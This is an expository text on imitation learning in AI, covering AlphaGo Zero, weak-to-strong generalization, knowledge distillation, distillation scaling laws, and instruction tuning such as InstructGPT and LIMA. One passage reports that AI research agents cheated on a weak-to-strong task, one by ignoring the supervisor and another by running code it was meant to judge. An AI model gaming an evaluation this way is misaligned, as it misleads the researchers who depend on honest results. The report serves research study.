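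During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through possible continuations. The move-predicting network suggested which moves to consider, and the program judged the resulting positions partly by the second network's estimate and partly by quickly playing the game to the end. The original move-predicting network, trained to imitate people, suggested moves better than the stronger, self-trained network. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

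AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random weights and gave the program only the rules. A single network returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. Before each move in training, the program searches 1,600 continuations, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game it also knows the winner, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises:

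(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss that behavioural cloning uses, with the search in place of the expert. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by imitation, but from a slower and stronger version of itself. As the network improves, the search improves too, giving the network a better target to imitate.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. The table gives their ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

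| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. This suggests that starting from human games held Master back, although Master also relied on hand-written descriptions of the board, so the human games may not be the only reason it lost.

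Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training and 51.3% after 40. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, was beating the human-trained player within a day. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. For an imitator, predicting more human moves meant playing better, but a program that has found better moves than people play must sometimes choose different ones.

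This approach requires a simulator that follows the rules exactly and a result that nobody can dispute, as in Go. Most tasks in kitchens, hospitals and offices have neither.

### Beating every demonstrator by imitation alone

A learner can sometimes outperform all its demonstrators without any reward. Suppose 101 cooks each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model trained on all their choices learns how often they chose each option, so the option it gives the highest probability is the majority's choice.

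The model benefits from this only if it picks the option most cooks chose. If it picks options in the proportions it has learned, it is right 60% of the time, like the cooks. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, when every expert contributes equally in every situation, the average reward of an imitator that picks this way is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

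Language models have a setting for this, called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most probable option. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the onion example become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At a temperature near zero, the model always stirs.

The experts don't all have to be good at the same things. Suppose one chef knows fish, one soup and one pastry, and outside their own field each picks at random among ten options. When the dish is fish, the right option has a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.4, averaged over the three chefs, and each wrong option has about 0.07. Each chef is right 40% of the time over all three fields, while an imitator that always takes the most probable option is right every time. But if two of the three chefs had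 learned the same wrong way to cook fish, the imitator would copy their mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models never received the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300, and a third from those up to 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed the best players in its training data.

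The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players were too alike. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player differs from a 2,000 player in more than random mistakes. Stronger players did choose less varied moves, although Zhang and colleagues could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

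### Learning from a weaker supervisor

So far the demonstrators have been at least as capable as the learner was at the start. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried the reverse at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise models much more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then let it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
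2. Train a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. For comparison, train the same large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from its supervisor's level towards its own ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

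Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of the best added method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 0.5 for the largest students; about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
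| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 if student and supervisor are close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 |

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the student already has most of the ability it needs. Similarly, an experienced cook given only a trainee's list of dishes marked "too salty" can work out what the trainee means and then rely on their own palate, even if the trainee mislabelled some of the dishes.

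No added method worked well on every task, and each task needed a different one. On the language tasks, an extra term in the loss made the student more confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, the labels passed through a series of models of intermediate size, each larger than the last, before reaching the student. For the chatbot answers, the student first trained on the text of the conversations without any ratings.

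### When the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited data and enough training, a student that fits its supervisor's labels should reproduce them, including the mistakes, and so have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had trained on every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

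Students also copied their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student can agree with its correct labels on at most 60% of examples, so any agreement beyond that must consist of shared mistakes. Agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, even though they have more capacity to fit them.

Later theory supports the concern about training for too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses image-recognition networks and finds that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against excessive training, and concludes that the supervisor needs to be well calibrated, meaning its confidence should match how often it is right.

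The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that can represent only certain patterns. Such a student filters out the part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent and inherits the rest:

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would result if A is 2 and the supervisors' error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. The student improves on its supervisors if it filters out the 4, which leaves an error of 3, and does worse if it filters out only the 1, which leaves 6. A trainee who mislabels dishes at random may therefore be a better supervisor than a more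 accurate one who always calls fish too salty, because "fish is too salty" is an easy rule to learn.

Li and Cai proved that unlabelled examples, however many there are, can't always reveal whether a student will beat its supervisor. For one pair of cases that look identical without correct answers, any procedure for predicting this does no better than a coin toss on at least one of the two. A limited number of trustworthy labels can settle the question.

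This work assumes a simple student whose training responds linearly to the labels, so it may not apply directly to large language models. But *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the same pattern, in which students inherit systematic mistakes and confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the new examples differ from the training data. Errors that stem from a teacher's own objectives would be systematic too. Earlier explanations for why students improve at all assumed they had some advantage over the teacher, such as more capacity or stopping training early, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) questions whether they need one.

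The largest practical gains came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days and about $18,000 proposing and testing ideas, and reached 0.97. The student model had four billion weights and its supervisor had half a billion.

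One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how a student can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes. The task was to say which of two answers was better, so swapping their order should reverse the verdict. The method used a signal inside the student that reversed when the answers were swapped. It gave more weight to the supervisor's labels that agreed with this signal and much less to those that didn't. It then adjusted the student to make its verdicts confident and consistent under swapping. This last step didn't use the supervisor's labels.

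Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Some agents cheated. One ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries.

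When Wen and colleagues tried one of the successful methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The method relied on the untrained student's own preferences between answers, which were too weak in this case to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped.

All these experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models had no specific training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Models trained on human writing have had extensive training in predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong, so a student model may copy human supervisors' mistakes much more easily than a small model's.

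## Training one model on another's output probabilities: distillation from 2006

In the weak-to-strong experiments, a small model supervised a large one. But engineers usually want a small, cheap model that does what a large, expensive one does. Distillation began as a way to produce such a model.

### Compressing an ensemble

In 2006, the most accurate models were often ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of models. They were too slow to run in a search engine and too big to fit in a hearing aid. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained a single small model to imitate a whole ensemble.

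The ensemble supplies the answers, so this training needs many inputs but no correct labels. Buciluǎ and colleagues made extra inputs with an algorithm called MUNGE. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post with a version of the code, describes how the algorithm pairs each example with its nearest neighbour and swaps some of their values at random. With medical records, for example, it might swap the blood pressures of two similar patients, producing two invented but plausible records for the ensemble to label.

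The small networks were often as accurate as the ensembles, with about a thousandth as many weights. A network of that size can evidently represent a good solution, even if ordinary training on the original data doesn't find it.

### Soft labels and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name and form. An ordinary label for a photograph puts all the probability on one answer, such as "BMW". A trained model also gives small probabilities to the wrong answers. For a photograph of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The full set of probabilities, called a soft label, therefore shows which things the model treats as similar. It can also show that an image is a borderline case, as Cho and Hariharan (2019) point out in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*.

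But very small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss. Suppose that, given a handwritten 2, a teacher assigns a probability of one in a million to "3" and one in a billion to "7". For a 2 with a different shape, the two probabilities might be reversed. The difference is informative, yet a student that failed to learn it would have almost the same loss.

Hinton and colleagues solved this by raising the temperature T, which divides the raw scores z:

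q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

| Option | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| B | 3 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| C | 1 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The columns add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

For the handwritten 2, a temperature of 4 raises the probability of "3" from a millionth to about 1/32 of the probability of "2". It raises the probability of "7" from a billionth to about 1/178 of the probability of "2", so both now affect the loss.

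The teacher and the student use the same high temperature during training, and the student goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards. If the correct answers are available, the loss can include them too:

loss = α H(correct answer, student at 1) + (1 − α) T² H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is cross-entropy, and α sets the weight of the correct answers. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small α.

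The factor T² keeps the two parts in balance. At a temperature of 1, the slope for each score is again the student's probability minus the teacher's, q − p. At a higher temperature the slope is (q − p)/T, and q − p also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T². For a student that starts with equal scores for A, B and C, the slope for A is −0.53 at a temperature of 1 but only −0.043 at 4. Multiplying by 4², or 16, makes it −0.69, which is about the original size.

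If the teacher's scores and the student's scores each average zero, the slope times T² approaches (z − v)/N at very high temperatures, where z is the student's score, v is the teacher's score and N is the number of options. The student is then learning to match the teacher's raw scores, as Caruana and his collaborators had already trained students to do. Lower temperatures give less weight to very low scores, which may be mostly noise, and this helped the smallest students. Those with 30 units per layer learned best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while for those with 300 or more, anything above 8 worked about equally well.

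### Recognising a digit it never saw

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their teacher got 67 of the 10,000 test images wrong. A smaller network got 146 wrong after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft labels. The comparison slightly favours distillation, because the network trained without soft labels had no protection against memorising its training examples.

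Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images, though the teacher had learned from 3s. Without any adjustment, the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, or 87%. Most of its mistakes came from its bias for "3", a fixed amount the network adds to that digit's score whatever the image. The bias had become far too low because "3" was never the right answer in training. Raising it by 3.5 left only 14 threes wrong, or 98.6% correct. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test images, so the 98.6% is somewhat inflated.

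The student must have learned about 3s from the soft labels on other digits. The teacher gives a slightly higher probability of being a 3 to a 2 or an 8 that looks slightly like one, and thousands of such examples together show what makes a shape look like a 3. Someone who inspected only the student's training images would have had no reason to expect it to recognise 3s.

Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and 13.2% after a similar adjustment of its biases. A network that could answer only "7" or "8" would get about 80% wrong.

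Soft labels can also replace a lot of data. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recognition network, similar to one in Android's voice search, to classify short slices of sound. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 58.9% with all the data and 44.5% with 3% of it. Training on the same 3% with soft labels from a teacher trained on all the data gave 57.0%.

### Students that beat identical teachers

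A student does not have to be smaller than its teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave students the same design as their teachers but new random starting weights. The table shows the error rates (%) of four versions of the DenseNet network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories.

| Network | Teacher | Student | Student, wrong answers shuffled | Student, examples weighted |
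|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

All four students outperformed their teachers. On an easier set with ten categories, five of eight students outperformed their teachers and three, all large networks, did slightly worse. Two small language models also improved, but only when they trained on the correct words as well as the teacher's probabilities. Using each student as the next teacher brought further gains, which levelled off after a few generations.

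The last two columns show the results of testing possible explanations. A soft label might help just by giving less weight to examples on which the teacher is unsure. To test this, Furlanello and colleagues used the correct labels and weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability. That lowered the error rate by only 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.0 for full distillation. In the other test, they kept the teacher's highest probability but shuffled the rest among the other answers. That lowered the error rate by 0.4 points, so more than half of the benefit seems to depend on which wrong answer gets which probability. This breakdown is rough, because two students of the same teacher with different random starting weights had error rates of 16.95% and 17.61%.

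Another explanation is that soft labels are less noisy. In the onion example, the cook stirs with a probability of 0.4 and the chef with 0.7. A record of the chef stirring gives a slope of −0.6 for the cook's stirring score, and a record of anything else gives +0.4. These average to the correct slope of −0.3, but any single record moves the score too far or in the wrong direction. The chef's full probabilities give −0.3 every time. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on GPT-2 medium, an older language model. Students with a teacher of the same size needed fewer training steps to reach a given loss, and the reduction was largest on text where the next token was hardest to predict.

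Noise reduction is a better explanation for faster learning than for a student outperforming its teacher, because the teacher's probabilities still contain its errors. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) suggests instead that each generation keeps what the previous one learned and learns more from the data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that researchers still disagree about why distillation works.

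### How faithful the copy is

A student that beats its teacher can't be an exact copy, because a copy would make the same mistakes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured how often student and teacher give the same top answer. With a small network and handwritten digits, the two agreed on more than 99% of new images. On CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, even the best of many training methods produced only 86% agreement.

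Even some of that agreement doesn't come from copying, since two networks that are usually right will usually agree. Stanton and colleagues checked this by measuring how often students of another, independently trained teacher agreed with the first teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did.

The students disagreed with their teachers mainly because training did not find the right weights. They could disagree even about images they had trained on. In a simplified test, a student matched its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Small size was not the cause, because students with the same design as their teachers also disagreed with them. More training images helped only a little.

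Weights for a perfect copy existed in that test, because the teacher had them. Stanton and colleagues started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. The student ended in almost perfect agreement with the teacher when the mixture had 37.5% of the teacher's weights, but settled on a different solution when it had 25% or less. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on new images compared with 77.2% for unrelated random weights.

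Copying the teacher more closely does not always improve the student's performance. When teacher and student had the same design, adding training images raised their agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble, both agreement and accuracy rose. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students follow their teachers and how well they perform. A theoretical analysis, *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), also describes students that match an imperfect teacher more closely without improving at the task. A student's test score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the teacher's behaviour it has acquired.

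### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Improving the teacher can also make the student worse, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. In *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap* (2020), a 14-layer student became less accurate once its teacher had more than 32 layers. The distillation loss kept rising as the teacher grew, so the student matched its teacher less closely.

*Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which a larger teacher makes fewer errors but the student falls further short of it. A larger teacher's soft labels may also be less useful. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that larger image-recognition teachers give the wrong answers more similar probabilities, so the probabilities for the garbage truck and the carrot would be closer together.

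Cho and Hariharan's remedy was to stop the teacher's training early. Another is to put a medium-sized assistant model between teacher and student, much as Burns and colleagues passed their chess labels through models of intermediate size. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) reports that in earlier work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, adding steps improved the student, up to three steps.

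### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured these effects in language models. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The resulting formula predicts the student's loss L_S on real text, usually to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor g is:

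g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here L̃_S is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are further positive constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises, which produces the capacity gap. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.5, 2.3 and 2.1, and the student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.30, 0.40 and 0.65 respectively. The student's losses are then 2.80, 2.70 and 2.75, so the second teacher is the best choice.

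The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A small teacher trained for a long time is therefore as good as a large one with the same loss, and takes less compute to run.

Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when data and computation are limited and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. With enough data or computation, ordinary training always matches distillation, although larger students need more of either to reach that point. If someone has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better result for the same total computation.

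Running the teacher also takes a lot of computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token, and six to train on it. With a teacher of 10 billion weights and a student of one billion, each token therefore takes about 20 billion operations for the teacher and 6 billion for the student. Saving the teacher's probabilities lets several students train on them without running the teacher again.

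### Compact models in 2026

The French company Mistral had a suitable teacher already: Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion weights. *Ministral 3* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how it made three smaller models:

1. Prune the 24-billion-weight model to 14 billion by removing the parts that contribute least to its output.
2. Train the pruned model on the original model's probabilities.
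3. Prune the result to 8 billion weights and train it in the same way, then repeat for 3 billion.

Mistral trained the students on one to three trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3. It trained them to minimise KL(P‖Q) alone, because adding a loss term for predicting the actual next token did not help. The table gives the base models' scores.

| Test | Original, 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
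|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

Factual knowledge fell most as the models shrank, while all three students beat the original at mathematics. The choice of teacher may be part of the reason. Mistral found that the smallest student did better at mathematics and code when it learned from a version of the teacher already trained to follow instructions than when it learned from the base version, while its factual knowledge was almost unchanged. Busbridge and colleagues' law does not cover this difference, since it predicts loss on web text rather than scores on particular tasks.

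Mistral also encountered the capacity gap. The stronger Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher than Mistral Small 3.1 at this stage, but a stronger teacher helped during later fine-tuning. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) used an assistant model about half the size of the original to bridge the gap.

For fine-tuning, the best teachers were models that had already trained on human preferences. Their students kept an advantage even after they were trained on human preferences themselves. Unwanted tendencies might also pass from teacher to student. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student can inherit a teacher's bias even when the text it trains on is unbiased.

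Distillation doesn't always repair the damage from pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a publicly available Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on the original model's output probabilities for about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test. It differed from the study's other models in its data and later training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

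All these methods need the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. Without them, a student can learn only from text that the teacher writes. A teacher whose probabilities are available can also supply them for text that the student wrote, which is called on-policy distillation.

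## Language models trained on human writing and human-written answers

For language models, the chain of teachers and students starts with human writing. Training on that writing, called pretraining, is behavioural cloning on a very large scale, with each token treated as one of the writer's actions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation learning the dominant framework for understanding how language models train. As with other models trained by behavioural cloning, a language model's output can drift away from the kind of writing it was trained on, because the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

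### One model, many writers

Unlike ALVINN, which copied one driver at a time, a language model copies a huge number of writers who would continue the same sentence differently. It can predict a continuation better if it infers what kind of writer produced the text so far.

Suppose half the recipes in the training text are British and half American. Where a recipe calls for a certain herb, British writers put "coriander" 90% of the time and Americans 5%, and otherwise both put "cilantro". A model that ignores the difference gives "coriander" a probability of 47.5%. But suppose the recipe has already mentioned an "aubergine", a word found in 90% of the British recipes and 5% of the American ones. The writer is then British with a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, which raises the probability of "coriander" to 86%. On recipes with an aubergine, using this clue lowers the average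 loss from 0.73 to 0.41. The general rule is:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next token | writer, text)

The closer the model's predictions come to this sum, the lower its loss, and it doesn't need to store a list of writers to get close. Whoever supplies the start of a text therefore chooses, in effect, which writer the model imitates in the rest.

Writers also invent characters, and a plausible continuation of a story has to fit what each character wants and knows, so pretraining favours models that can keep track of this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference.

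This versatility makes a base model awkward to use, because an answer is only one of many things that can follow a question on a web page. Even a finished assistant can continue a request instead of answering it when the request isn't in its usual format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as part of a conversation, it treated them as a line in a programming file and wrote the rest of the file. Engineers can steer a base model with a prompt that makes a helpful answer the most likely continuation. One early prompt of this kind contained fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers has a similar effect without the long prompt.

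### InstructGPT's forty demonstrators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used the contractors' work to make InstructGPT.

The training set had 12,725 prompts with answers. The contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, and the other 1,430 came from customers. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'. OpenAI also turned some instructions into several examples each, so the set had fewer distinct instructions than examples.

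Fine-tuning made 16 passes over these examples. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people preferred its answers when training continued, so predicting a contractor's exact words is evidently a different task from writing an answer that people like.

Preference training came next. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the fine-tuned models. A separate model learned to give each answer a score r, using this loss for every pair:

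loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning on another 31,144 customer prompts then trained InstructGPT to write high-scoring answers. A penalty discouraged large changes from the probabilities it had learned from the demonstrations, so they still influenced its answers.

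Both kinds of training helped. The contractors liked GPT-3's answers least. They preferred its answers when it was given a carefully chosen prompt, and liked those of the model trained only on demonstrations better still. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's in about 73% of comparisons, and to plain GPT-3's in 85%. Even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

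About 96% of the training data was in English, but InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages. It is very unlikely to have learned those languages from the contractors, so the demonstrations may mostly have taught it when to use abilities it already had.

### How much a thousand examples can do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested this idea with far fewer demonstrations. They took LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. The examples came from these sources:

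| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | 400 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 |
| Stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum | 150 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers themselves | 200 |
| An existing collection of language tasks | 50 |

The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another project. It could hold a conversation although its training examples included none, and adding just 30 conversations greatly improved this ability.

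Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

LIMA's results show that a little fine-tuning can make a good general assistant. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't teach anything else, because the researchers did not try to teach LIMA a difficult new skill. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly notes that simple methods had matched full training only up to a point. The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on three separate findings, namely that a few examples, a change to a few weights, or a good prompt can be enough. Critics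 have exploited the lack of a definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities".

Direct tests of whether language models can learn new skills have had mixed results. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. They also cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability that the base models lacked.

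### How copying answers teaches a model to make things up

Training a model to copy people who know more than it does can teach it to guess confidently. Suppose a contractor has to say where a little-known sculptor was born, looks it up, and writes "Hull". The training example contains the question and the answer but not the search. If the model already has this fact, it learns to state what it knows. If it doesn't, training can still make "Hull" more probable, but on other questions the model learns to name a town with confidence. "I don't know" becomes very improbable because the contractor never wrote it.

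Leo Gao described this problem in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let h stand for the information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. The best prediction the model can make is:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

Drawing an answer from these probabilities is equivalent to guessing h and then answering as if the guess were known to be true. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator can learn to ask unnecessary questions. Gao notes that reinforcement learning rewards a model for being as confident as its knowledge justifies. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

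Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect. They first checked which facts a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. With each set, they took one answer at a temperature of 0 and 16 at 0.5. They used the answers to sort the facts into four groups by how well the model knew them. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on facts from one group, and tested every copy on new questions covering all four groups.

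| Facts used for fine-tuning | Base model's answers to them | Accuracy at the best stopping point (%) | After 50 passes (%) | After 50 passes, on highly known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right at temperature zero | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right at temperature zero | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | Right only at the higher temperature | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
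| Unknown | Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

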